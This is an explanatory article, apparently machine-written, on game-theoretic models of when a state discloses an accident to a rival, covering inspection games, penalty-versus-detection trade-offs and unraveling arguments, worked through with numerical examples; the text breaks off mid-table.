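# Game-theoretic models of voluntary accident disclosure between rival states

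## The decision to warn a rival, and how it is modelled

A state that has had a dangerous accident can warn its rivals or say nothing. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about SARS in February 2003, though provincial officials had reported the outbreak to Beijing the previous November. Models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, predict whether a state will warn its rivals. Economists and political scientists have built these models since the 1960s, mostly to study firms, sellers or laboratories, and the results hold for governments only under conditions that differ from model to model.

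Suppose that a state runs a secret laboratory near a border, where scientists work on a virus that kills cattle. A filter fails and some of the virus escapes. It may die out in the surrounding fields, or it may reach herds on both sides of the border. The neighbouring state, a rival, has a large stock of vaccine and is eager to know what happens in the laboratory. Its intelligence service may or may not find out about the leak. The government that owns the laboratory has a day or two to decide whether to warn its rival.

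### What the sender weighs

That government is the sender, and its rival is the receiver. Chance first determines whether an accident happens, and only the sender learns the result. The sender then warns the receiver or stays silent. The receiver responds to the warning or the silence by deciding whether to stop buying the sender's beef, whether to ship vaccine, and whether to speed up its own virus programme. If the sender stays silent about an accident, the accident may still become known later.

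When a state warns a rival that a cattle virus has escaped from its laboratory, it incurs two costs. The reaction cost, S, is mostly lost beef exports. The inference cost, I, arises because the rival learns what the laboratory works on. The state also gains help, H, which consists of the vaccine it receives and the herds that survive. If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless others discover the accident, which happens with detection probability d and brings a penalty, F.

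Measure everything against an accident that nobody ever discovers. Warning is then worth H − S − I, and silence is worth −dF, the penalty multiplied by its probability. The sender warns when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

H + dF ≥ S + I.

Suppose S = 30, I = 20, H = 15 and F = 100. A warning lowers the sender's payoff by 35 (30 + 20 − 15), while silence lowers it by 100d on average, so warning is at least as good as silence once d, the chance of discovery, reaches 0.35. If d is 0.2, the expected loss from silence is 20 and the sender keeps quiet. If d is 0.5, the expected loss is 50 and the sender warns its rival. The units are arbitrary. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on game theory for students of international conflict, Slantchev (2014) explains that such numbers represent only a player's preferences, including its attitude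 to risk.

F is the total loss from discovery, including losses that a warning would also have caused. If discovery brings the same beef ban and reveals the same secrets as a warning would have, those losses make up 50 of the 100, and only the other 50 is punishment for hiding the accident. Without that punishment, F would be 50, and the sender would stay silent unless the chance of discovery was at least 0.70.

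| Change to the example | Warning pays once d reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| The laboratory holds no secrets (I = 0) | 0.15 |
| A harsher trade ban (S = 60) | 0.65 |
| No outside help (H = 0) | 0.50 |
| Help worth as much as the warning costs (H = 50) | 0 |
| No extra punishment for hiding (F = 50) | 0.70 |

Parts of this condition are well known in other fields. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) studied people who have broken a rule and can confess to an authority. Such a person confesses if the sanction for confessing is no larger than the sanction for getting caught times the probability of getting caught. That is the baseline with H and I at zero. The authority in their model sets the sanction for confessing just low enough that people confess, but nobody sets sanctions this way between rival states. With d at 0.2, S would have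 to fall from 30 to 15 before the sender in the example gave a warning. However, the receiver bans beef to keep its own herds healthy, and a ban mild enough to induce a warning may be too mild to stop the virus.

Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, came closer to the problem states face. In their model, a country that has detected an outbreak reports it if the cost of trade sanctions (S) is no more than the expected harm that medical assistance would prevent (H). They then add a penalty (F) for any country that suffers an epidemic it had not reported. Since they assume that nobody can hide a full epidemic, d becomes the chance that an unreported outbreak grows into one, and the country reports if H + dF ≥ S. This condition leaves out I, which seems reasonable for a natural disease but much less so for a leak from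 a weapons laboratory.

S grows with the sender's dependence on trade. Laxminarayan and Malani note that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism when it reported cholera in 1991, far more than the epidemic cost it at home. H is smaller if the sender has good vaccines and doctors. I depends on how much the receiver already knew and what it does with the news. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster, so I could sometimes be negative. Spies and satellites raise d, and so does the accident itself if it spreads, since sick cattle on the receiver's side of the border would reveal it. F is perhaps the least dependable term. Laxminarayan and Malani doubt that a penalty would deter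 much, because a country in an epidemic has little left to lose and other governments find it awkward to punish it.

Governments seem to respond to these terms. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined how many countries reported meningitis to the WHO. Reporting fell after vaccination requirements for the Hajj, the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca, began in 1988. After 1996, when a mechanism for providing vaccine was in place, reporting rose among countries that had not previously reported outbreaks. The requirements plausibly raised S, and the vaccine plausibly raised H. The true number of cases may also have changed, so these statistical associations are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

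These models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Slantchev considers that tolerable for finding general conditions but possibly very misleading for explaining a particular government's choice. With accidents, the assumption can fail at the outset, because the director of the laboratory may hide the failed filter from the capital. The person who weighs d against F is then an official who fears dismissal or prison and does not consider beef exports.

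### What the receiver can work out

The sender knows whether the filter failed, but the receiver does not. Game theorists call this private information. For years they had no good way to model it, because a player who does not know what the other side stands to gain cannot predict what it will do. John Harsanyi solved the problem in three papers published in 1967 and 1968. In his method, chance picks the sender's "type" (here, accident or no accident) at the start of the game, and the receiver knows the odds of each type but not which one was picked. Slantchev traces the work to studies that the US government funded during the Cold War to find ways of analysing Soviet behaviour.

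Say that the receiver puts the odds of an accident in any given year at 10 percent, and the year passes without a call. What it should now believe depends on how often a sender in trouble would have called. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability of an accident followed by silence by the probability of silence from any cause. If a sender that has had an accident warns with probability w, then

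P(accident, given silence) = 0.1(1 − w) / (1 − 0.1w).

When w is 0, silence is uninformative, and the receiver's probability that an accident occurred stays at 10 percent. That probability drops to about 2.2 percent when w is 0.8 and to zero when w is 1. A year without a warning therefore reassures the receiver more when it expects its rival to disclose accidents.

But the sender chooses w partly by guessing what the receiver will do. Each side's best plan depends on the other's, so the modeller has to solve for both at once, as with simultaneous equations. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy and the beliefs fit the strategies the players use.

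Suppose that when the sender stays silent, the receiver can search for signs of an accident, for instance by testing cattle at border markets. A search lowers the receiver's payoff by 5 and always finds a hidden accident if there was one. Finding one raises its payoff by 100, because it can then vaccinate in time. Nothing else can expose the sender, so d, the probability that a hidden accident is exposed, is now the probability that the receiver searches.

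The receiver cannot settle on always searching after silence or on never searching. If it always searched, the sender would always warn, so silence would mean that nothing had happened, and each search would lower the receiver's payoff by 5 without finding anything. If it never searched, the sender would never warn, and silence would leave the risk at 10 percent. The receiver would then do better to search, because a search would add 10 to its payoff on average and subtract only 5.

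The remaining equilibrium is in mixed strategies, so each side chooses between its actions at random with fixed probabilities. The receiver searches after 35 percent of silences. This is the same threshold as in the baseline, the only value of d at which the sender does equally well by warning or hiding. The sender warns after 10 accidents in 19, or about 53 percent, because that rate lowers the receiver's belief that silence hides an accident to 5 percent, where the receiver does equally well by searching or not.

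The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a long-running dispute over whether players in such models really randomise or whether the probabilities represent the opponent's uncertainty. Uncertainty is the more natural reading for governments, since ministers are unlikely to decide at random how to handle a livestock epidemic. The receiver cannot tell whether the agriculture ministry or the generals will win the argument in the sender's capital, and 53 percent is its estimate of the probability that the agriculture ministry will.

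### Why the costs of a warning are not fixed

The search example derived d from the game but took S and I as given. S and I also arise within the game, because both result from the receiver's reaction to a warning, which depends on what the receiver thinks the warning means.

Suppose the sender's virus programme is either advanced or ordinary, and the sender loses 40 if the receiver concludes that it is advanced and nothing if the receiver concludes that it is ordinary. If the receiver thinks the two are equally likely after a warning, the expected loss from revealed secrets, I, is 20, the figure used so far. If the receiver expects only states with ordinary programmes to warn, I is 0 and the threshold for d falls to 0.15. If it expects only states with advanced programmes to warn, I is 40 and the threshold rises to 0.55. I therefore affects which states warn, but it also depends on which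 states the receiver expects to warn.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) solves a model of two AI laboratories in which the decision to warn and the rival's interpretation of a warning affect each other. One laboratory can publish proof of a dangerous capability, but the other may infer that it is falling behind and accelerate. A laboratory that is further ahead loses more when its rival speeds up, so it withholds warnings more often. The rival knows this and therefore infers less progress from any warning it receives.

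If no sender ever warns, the probability of a warning is zero, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. The modeller therefore has to specify separately what the receiver would believe about a state that unexpectedly sent a warning, and this choice can greatly affect the model's results. When the reward for reporting is small, Ding finds a second equilibrium in which every laboratory stays silent because its rival would take any warning as a sign of an advanced programme.

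The sender's loss from staying silent also depends on what importers believe. Importers who suspect an accident may stop buying beef before any warning. Laxminarayan and Malani make the probability of such a ban depend on importers' beliefs, which are updated by Bayes' rule when the country stays silent. They conclude that sanctions imposed on suspicion make countries more willing to report, since a country that already faces some risk of a ban gives up less by reporting. If importers would ban the sender's beef one time in five without a warning, silence loses the sender another 6 on average and the threshold falls from 0.35 to 0.29. The baseline inequality therefore covers only the sender's half of the problem. It gives the right answer for any particular S, I and d, but does not explain where those values come from.

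### Where the models part ways

Much depends on whether the receiver can check the warning. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) uses the standard definition of verifiable evidence, under which the sender cannot lie but may withhold part of the truth. Virus samples and the site of the leak come close to meeting this definition. A telephone call advising the neighbours to vaccinate is what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check.

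A single accident usually involves both kinds of message. In a revised version of the outbreak paper, under the same title, Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) assume that a country can prove a positive test result but not how likely it was to have an outbreak beforehand. In the earlier version, they point out that negative results are easy to fake, because a government can test only people it knows to be healthy. Similarly, the sender in the example can prove that this filter failed but can hardly prove that the others did not. A seller with audited accounts may be able to prove its claims without loss, but a state that lets foreign inspectors into a secret laboratory raises I.

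A rival may also suspect that a warning is exaggerated. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two laboratories that can share evidence of danger, and finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself.

The models also differ over whether the receiver knows that there is something to tell. If an explosion shows up on every seismograph in the region, the receiver knows that the sender has something to explain, and a refusal to explain looks bad. When the receiver knows that the sender holds checkable evidence, and disclosure costs nothing, the receiver takes silence to mean the worst possible news, so every sender with better news discloses it. This argument is known as unraveling. A leaking filter leaves no such trace. Most silent years are years without an accident, so a sender that hides one can pass for a sender that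 had none. Ali and colleagues list doubt about whether the sender has any evidence among the known obstacles to unraveling, together with disclosure costs and receivers who are naive about silence. The cattle case has at least two of these obstacles: a 90 percent chance that nothing happened, and a warning that costs 50 before any help arrives.

The decision to warn also depends on who else will learn of the accident. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, the WHO supplies the assistance, the trading partners impose the sanctions, and the two cannot coordinate, so H and S come from different audiences for the same report. A warning about the cattle virus has at least three audiences: whoever sends vaccine, the countries that buy beef, and the officers who run the rival's own virus programme. If the sender could tell the vaccine supplier alone, S and I would drop out and the sender would warn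 at any value of d, since H is positive. But vaccinating every herd along a border takes weeks of work in open fields, where the rival's satellites, which pass over every day, could detect it.

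## From 1962: inspection games and the trade-off between detection and punishment

The first models of a state hiding an event came out of the attempt to ban nuclear tests. Seismographs detect both underground explosions and earthquakes from far away, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell the two apart without inspecting the site. Brac (1984) recounts in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* that after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union agreed to at most three inspections of suspicious tremors a year. The United States first asked for 10 to 20 and then for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, so the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

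Ordinary sampling theory assumes that defects occur at random, as they do when a factory inspector tests one light bulb in fifty. It is a poor guide to using a handful of arms-control visits, because a government planning a secret test times it with the inspector's remaining visits in mind. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, therefore treated the choice of what to inspect as a game. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace a branch of game theory to this kind of arms-control work. The field now also covers auditing, insurance and pollution.

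### One visit, one chance to cheat

The first case has a single period. A state under a test ban either complies or holds a secret test, and the receiver, here an inspector, either visits or does not. Neither knows the other's choice when choosing. The state gains 20 from a secret test if the inspector does not visit and loses 80 if the inspector does, since a visit always finds the evidence. The inspector loses 5 by visiting and 50 if a test goes undiscovered.

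| State's payoff, inspector's payoff | Inspector visits | Inspector stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| State conceals a test | −80, −5 | 20, −50 |
| State complies | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

As in the search for sick cattle, neither side can settle on one action, so the equilibrium is in mixed strategies. If the inspector visits with probability d, concealment gives the state an average payoff of 20(1 − d) − 80d. Complying gives it zero, so the state does equally well either way when d is 0.2. If the state conceals with probability q, a visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 5 but prevents an average loss of 50q, so the inspector does equally well either way when q is 0.1. In equilibrium, the inspector visits in one period out of five and the state conceals a test in one period out of ten.

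The inspector's payoffs fix the state's rate, and the state's payoffs fix the inspector's. Most of the surprising results about inspections follow from this.

### A quota of visits

In Dresher's model, an inspector has m visits to spread over n periods. The violator breaks the agreement at most once and can count the visits as they happen. A successful violation is worth 1 to the violator, getting caught is worth −1 and never violating is worth 0. The inspector's payoffs are the negatives of these. The game's value to the violator at the start is w(n, m). Once the visits have run out, violating is safe, so w(n, 0) = 1. If the inspector has a visit for every remaining period, the violator can gain nothing and the value is 0. In all other cases, each period is a two-by-two game in which waiting leads to a shorter version of the same game.

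| Violator's payoff | Violates now | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | w(n − 1, m − 1) |
| Inspector does not visit | 1 | w(n − 1, m) |

Solving this small game for its mixed strategies gives the recursion

w(n, m) = [w(n − 1, m) + w(n − 1, m − 1)] / [2 + w(n − 1, m − 1) − w(n − 1, m)].

Suppose there are two periods and one visit. If the inspector visits in the first period and the violator waits, the second period is uninspected and worth 1 to the violator. If the inspector saves the visit, the second period is worth 0. The recursion then gives a value of (0 + 1)/(2 + 1 − 0), or 1/3. The inspector holds the violator to this value by visiting in the first period with probability 1/3. Waiting is then worth 1/3 to the violator, and so is violating immediately, which succeeds with probability 2/3 and fails with probability 1/3.

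Dresher also proved a direct formula, which von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, derives as a special case of a more general one. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

w(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

This allows a rough estimate of how much the dispute over three or seven visits mattered, if each suspicious tremor is treated as one period. With ten such tremors a year, a cheater's expected gain is 0.48 under three visits and 0.04 under seven, so the four disputed visits remove almost all of the gain. With a hundred tremors, they reduce it only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.86. A better seismograph that cut the doubtful tremors from a hundred to ten would have helped the inspector far more than the extra visits.

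The recursion assumes that the inspector learns after every quiet period whether a violation has taken place, which a real inspector would not. Von Stengel points out that this assumption does no harm in Dresher's game, because after a successful violation there is nothing left to catch, so the inspector may as well act as if the violation were still to come. His own model allows several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last provides the material to complete a bomb. He shows that the inspector's best strategy stays the same however many violations the other side intends, provided that the penalty for each violation is a fixed multiple of its reward.

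### Why a doubled penalty may change nothing

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed what became the standard economic account of punishment. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) discusses it alongside the inspection game. In Becker's model, a would-be criminal compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Detection and penalty are therefore substitutes. If police officers are expensive, a government can employ fewer and raise the penalty. The condition H + dF ≥ S + I allows the same substitution. In the cattle example, doubling F halves the required d from 0.35 to 0.175.

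If the penalty in the test-ban game doubled from 80 to 160 and the inspector still visited one period in five, concealment would be worth −16 on average and the state would give it up. The inspector would then have no reason to visit and would save the cost by staying away. The rates balance again when 20(1 − d) = 160d, which gives a visiting rate of about 0.11. The concealment rate stays at 0.1 because the equation that determines it, 5 = 50q, does not contain the penalty.

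The inspector is no better off either. Visits now cost an average of 0.56 per period instead of 1, but the state gets away with a test in 8.9 percent of periods instead of 8, which raises the loss from undiscovered tests from 4 to 4.44. The total remains 5. Lowering the cost of a visit to 2.5 would have helped more, because it reduces concealment to 5 percent.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in 1989 and used it to criticize policy analysis in general. He objected that analysts treated the chance of detection as a feature of the environment when it was the choice of another player with its own interests. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that this criticism still held after the many commentaries on his work.

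The claim about penalties has held up less well. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that when both sides choose at the same time, the claim holds only for sufficiently small changes in payoffs and for choices from a short list. In the test-ban game, for example, a state that still gained 5 when caught testing would test every time. A penalty that turned the 5 into −80 would cut concealment from 100 percent to 10 percent, but lowering the payoff further to −160 would not reduce concealment any more.

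For the other limit, the inspector chooses a level of effort, and the marginal cost rises with each visit. If the marginal cost is 25d, it equals 5 at the old visiting rate of d = 0.2, and concealment is 10 percent as before. With a penalty of 160, the inspector reduces the rate to 0.11, where the marginal cost is 2.8, and concealment falls to 5.6 percent. A rising marginal cost is probably closer to how states inspect each other, since the tenth demand for access in a year causes more friction than the first.

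Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Participants could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them, in groups that changed every round. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was either 6 or 25. In theory, theft should have stayed at 50 percent under both penalties while inspections fell from 83 percent to 20. Instead, the harsher penalty reduced both, and inspections fell less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker's explanation is that people do not fully work out what their opponents' payoffs imply. A foreign ministry with a staff of analysts might come closer to the theory than these participants did, but nobody has tested this.

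### Announcing the inspection rate

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection was that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, had already studied an inspector that can move first by announcing its mixed strategy. The other side has promised to comply, so it can hardly announce a strategy that includes cheating. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, find this difference between the two sides reasonable for arms control.

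Suppose the inspector binds itself to visit in 20 percent of periods, or slightly more. Concealment no longer pays, so the state complies. The visiting rate is the same as before, but the inspector can no longer cut back when everything looks quiet, and the state knows it. Penalties also matter again, because a heavier one lets the inspector announce a lower rate.

| | Visiting rate | Concealment rate | Inspector's average loss |
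|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 80, no announcement | 20% | 10% | 5 |
| Penalty 160, no announcement | 11% | 10% | 5 |
| Penalty 80, binding announcement | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty 160, binding announcement | 11% | 0 | 0.56 |

So Becker's rule describes an inspector who can commit, and Tsebelis's result describes one who cannot.

Von Stengel extends Maschler's result to several periods and several violations. The inspector commits to the inspection rates it would have used anyway and announces them, which leads the other side to comply as long as any visits remain. Once the visits have run out, the other side violates as often as it can. With two periods and one visit, a violation happens only if the inspector uses the visit in the first period. If the penalty is b times the gain, the probability of this is 1/(2 + b), or one in three for b = 1 and one in ten for b = 8.

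This depends on two conditions. First, the announcement must be binding. Von Stengel imagines that a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds the other side can verify, decides each period whether the inspector goes. Second, the inspector must prefer compliance to a successful catch. If it earned a bounty of 50 for each catch and lost nothing from undiscovered tests, it would do best to announce an inspection rate just under 20 percent. The state would then cheat every time, and the inspector would collect about 9 per period. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, likewise finds that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations.

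### Which result fits states

A government that inspects a rival will find it hard to commit to a rate of inspection, because budgets shrink, relations improve, and a visit that might upset a summit is easy to postpone. A permanent inspectorate with rates set by treaty comes closer to Maschler's assumption of commitment. Reputation may be an alternative to formal commitment. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) shows that a patient inspector does as well as one who can commit. However, the inspector in that model faces a population of short-lived and imperfectly rational offenders, whereas a rival state is also patient and can wait until inspections become lax.

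The cost of inspecting matters most when no party can commit to a strategy in advance, because the concealment rate then equals the cost of a visit divided by the loss it averts. If an international agency inspects on behalf of its member states, the agency bears that cost while the states suffer the loss. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders its agent catches. In this model, a higher expected punishment can weaken deterrence because it lowers the maximum monitoring effort the authority can induce from the agent. If an inspectorate has found nothing for ten years, its members cannot easily tell whether it has deterred everyone or stopped trying. The inspected state is also harmed, even if it is innocent, when inspectors see military secrets.

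Becker's substitution of penalties for detection depends on the penalty being imposed, and no court can fine a great power. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) examined four historical cases of arms-control violations, including German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and North Korea's weapons programmes. Nobody disputes that these violations took place, so detection was not the weak point, but enforcement dragged on for years while the violators resisted penalties. If a state expects a penalty of 160 to follow discovery only one time in four, the penalty counts as 40, and the rate that a committed inspector must announce rises from 11 percent to 33 percent.

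Raising the nominal penalty may even make governments less likely to impose it. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, found in a laboratory experiment that people acting as judges were less willing to punish a suspect when the fine was large and the evidence uncertain. Governments weighing sanctions over an ambiguous tremor would have the same reason to hesitate, and would also fear retaliation. Against a great power, then, a moderate penalty with a high chance of detection seems safer than a severe penalty with a low one. Becker's advice to rely on severe penalties is more plausible against a small state that depends on its accusers for trade. Modellers have also paid more attention to the politics of verification. According to Avenhaus, Canty, Kilgour and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*,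 work since 1985 has dealt with far-reaching treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and with perceived failures of the nuclear non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea, and has increasingly examined how the technical and political sides of verification interact.

### Accidents nobody chose

A state chooses whether to conduct a secret test, so fear of punishment can deter it. But an accident, such as a filter failure in a virus laboratory, happens by chance. Punishment for concealment can change what the state does after an accident, and perhaps how carefully it maintains its filters.

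Tsebelis's result carries over to this case. In the cattle example the sender hides 9 accidents in 19. If F doubles from 100 to 200, the receiver searches after 17.5 percent of silences instead of 35 percent, and the sender still hides 9 in 19. (Some models from 2016 onwards go further and find heavier penalties that reduce disclosure.)

Because accidents happen by chance, disclosure also has a limit that the test-ban game lacks. In the cattle example, searching is worthwhile only if the probability that a silent sender is hiding an accident is at least 5 percent. If accidents happen in only 4 percent of years, the receiver never searches, so the sender never warns, whatever the penalty. A state that chose its own violations would commit more of them until inspections became worthwhile. If accidents happen in 20 percent of years, the sender warns after 15 of every 19. The more accident-prone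 state discloses a larger share of its accidents but hides about the same number, roughly four per century at either rate and just under five at the original rate of 10 percent. More dangerous accidents would lower the 5 percent threshold, since finding them in time would be worth more.

A binding announcement helps even when accidents are too rare for a search to be worthwhile. If the receiver commits to searching after 35 percent of silences, the sender does at least as well by warning of every accident as by staying silent. With accidents in 4 percent of years, the searches cost about 1.7 a year on average, while the warnings are worth 4 a year if the receiver values each one as much as finding the accident itself, namely 100. The difficulty is political, because the receiver has to keep paying for searches that never find anything, and a finance ministry will question the expense.

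The violator in Dresher's model can wait until the inspector has no visits left, but a state cannot choose when an accident happens. One may come in January, when the whole year's quota of visits is still available. Even so, a state that can count visits knows when none remain. If the inspector makes its last visit in September and no other source could reveal a leak, a state whose filter fails in October can stay silent until the new year without risk of detection.

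## 1980 to 1981: the argument that every state would disclose

A state that faces no inspections may still disclose an accident because of how its rival would interpret silence. Economists studying buyers and sellers worked out this argument, known as unraveling, in the early 1980s.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made an early version of this argument in a 1980 paper on takeover bids. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) extended it to sellers in general, and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gave a similar proof. Grossman concluded that if buyers can check every claim for free, the law need only forbid lying and does not have to force sellers to disclose.

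### Four laboratories

Suppose four states each run a virus laboratory near the border of the same rival. Each laboratory has a different safety grade, from 1 (the worst) to 4 (the best). The rival knows this but not which laboratory has which grade. Each government can prove its grade at no cost or say nothing. The rival trades more with a state when it attributes a higher grade to that state's laboratory, so the attributed grade can serve as the state's payoff.

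| Grades still silent | Average grade of the silent | Grades that gain from proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

If all four states stay silent, the rival treats each laboratory as average, and the state with grade 4 gains 1.5 by proving its grade. Once it does, the average grade of the silent states falls to 2, so the state with grade 3 gains by proving its own. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the state with grade 2 discloses too. The rival then knows that the last silent state has grade 1, so that state gets the same payoff whether or not it discloses. These steps don't have to happen one after another, because all four governments could work through the table in advance and announce their decisions on the same day.

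The chain cannot stop earlier, because as long as the silent states differ, at least one of them is better than their average. Milgrom proves the same result without a chain. Each state can secure at least its own grade by proving it. If the rival's beliefs are right on average, the four grades it attributes must add up to 10, the true total. A state could then get more than its own grade only if another got less, so each gets exactly its own.

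Vague statements do not help a sender either. Grossman imagines a box that can hold up to 100 apples. A seller who truthfully states that it holds at least six must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Likewise, if a state said its laboratory was "of at least grade 2", the rival would conclude that it was of grade 2.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those presented. If visitors had time to see only three of a state's forty laboratories, the state would show its best three, and the visitors would learn little about the other thirty-seven.

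### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that a state can prove its claims without expense or other harm to itself. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which nobody can check. Test records for a filter are more like the diamond's weight, while a government's praise for its own safety culture is more like the doctor's claim. Grossman's buyer can also check the diamond after the sale and return it if it weighs too little. A state that has let in infected cattle cannot undo the infection, so it needs to check the evidence first or be able to punish a lie. Proof also harms the state that provides it if it reveals secrets (I).

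Grossman offers warranties as a substitute for disclosure when nobody can check quality. A seller can guarantee a car against breakdown, and buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full guarantee has something to hide. A state could similarly promise to pay for any cattle killed abroad by a virus from its laboratory. For the promise to be credible, the rival would have to be able to trace the virus to the laboratory and make the state pay, which is unlikely if the state is a great power.

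The argument assumes that the receiver knows the sender is informed. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The assumption is reasonable for safety grades because every laboratory has one, although a government that has never tested its filters may not know its own grade. It is much less reasonable for accidents, because a state with no accident to report is also silent.

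The argument assumes that every sender wants to look safe. A poor country with few exports might prefer to look unsafe if that brought it vaccine and new equipment. If all four states wanted to look unsafe, the unraveling would run the other way. The state with grade 1 would be the first to prove its grade, and the rival would take silence to mean grade 4. The receiver therefore has to know what the sender wants before it can tell which grade the sender would most want to hide.

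The argument assumes that the receiver draws the full inference and acts on it. Milgrom's game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. He rules it out as unreasonable because a buyer would not ignore precise evidence that bears on the purchase, but governments sometimes do ignore such evidence. If the rival's leaders have told voters that the sender cannot be trusted, they may keep the border closed whatever the test records show, and the sender then has no reason to release them.

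### When the receiver is an opponent

Grossman's buyer decides only how much to pay, whereas a rival state pursues its own interests, often at the sender's expense, and may have secrets too. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) lets players make checkable statements before they compete and gives conditions under which they all reveal everything. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) describes one of the earlier paper's examples, in which firms sell the same product and each knows only its own costs. A firm earns less if its competitors think its costs are high, because they then produce more. Competitors therefore assume that a silent firm has the highest possible costs, so every firm discloses.

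For this argument to apply to two rival states, each must gain when the other thinks better of it, however good it really is. Each must also be able to prove that it is at least as good as it really is. A state with grade 3, for example, need only prove that its grade is no lower than 3. The first condition can easily fail. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides, that much depends on whether good news about a firm leads its competitors to produce less or more. If they produce more, firms tend to keep good news to themselves. Similarly, a state that proves it can study dangerous viruses safely may persuade its rival to expand its own programme.

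Hagenbach and colleagues showed that full disclosure can occur even when senders want different reputations. They draw an arrow from one type of sender to another whenever the first would gain by passing for the second. A worst-case type in a group is one that no other member wants to pass for. The receiver attributes a vague statement, or silence, to a worst-case type among the senders that could have sent it, so no sender gains by being vague. For this to produce full disclosure, every possible message must have a worst-case type, and each type must have a message of its own for which it is the worst case. If the arrows never form a loop, every message has a worst-case type. In the example of the four laboratories, all the arrows point towards higher grades, so the worst-case type is always the lowest grade that fits the message.

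A state with an advanced virus programme may want its rival to think the programme is ordinary, so that the rival does not speed up, while a state with an ordinary programme may want to seem advanced to deter an attack. Military secrets can therefore produce a loop, in which the ordinary state stays silent if its rival takes silence as a sign of an advanced programme, and the advanced state stays silent if the rival takes it as a sign of an ordinary one.

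Hagenbach and colleagues give an example of such a loop in which full disclosure can still survive. The receiver needs a response to silence that every type of sender likes even less than exposure, and it must be willing to choose that response without knowing which type it faces. A rival might threaten to break off all trade with any state whose programme it cannot classify, but the state will not believe the threat if carrying it out would hurt the rival too much. Full disclosure may also break down if a notification regime introduces a vague form that every type in a loop can truthfully file, because those types can then avoid revealing which type they are.

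These conditions require rivals to understand each other's motives well enough to tell which kind of state would want to pass for which. They also establish only that full disclosure is a possible equilibrium, whereas in Milgrom's sales game it is the only reasonable one. *False Modesty* finds that when receivers have private information of their own, as a rival with spies would, equilibria with less disclosure can exist alongside full disclosure. In one, nobody discloses, because the receiver would suspect that any sender who did so only just met the standard. In another, middling senders prove that they meet the standard, while the best ones rely on what the receiver already knows. In that case, a rival that assumed the worst about every silent state would misjudge some of the safest.

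### When the strong expose the weak

Senders may be worse off even when the argument works. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI adviser that shares the defender's goals knows which it is and can publish proof. Between states, the defender's own government could do the same. The attacker sees either the proof or its absence, then chooses how to attack.

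| Defender's payoff, attacker's payoff | Strong defender | Weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

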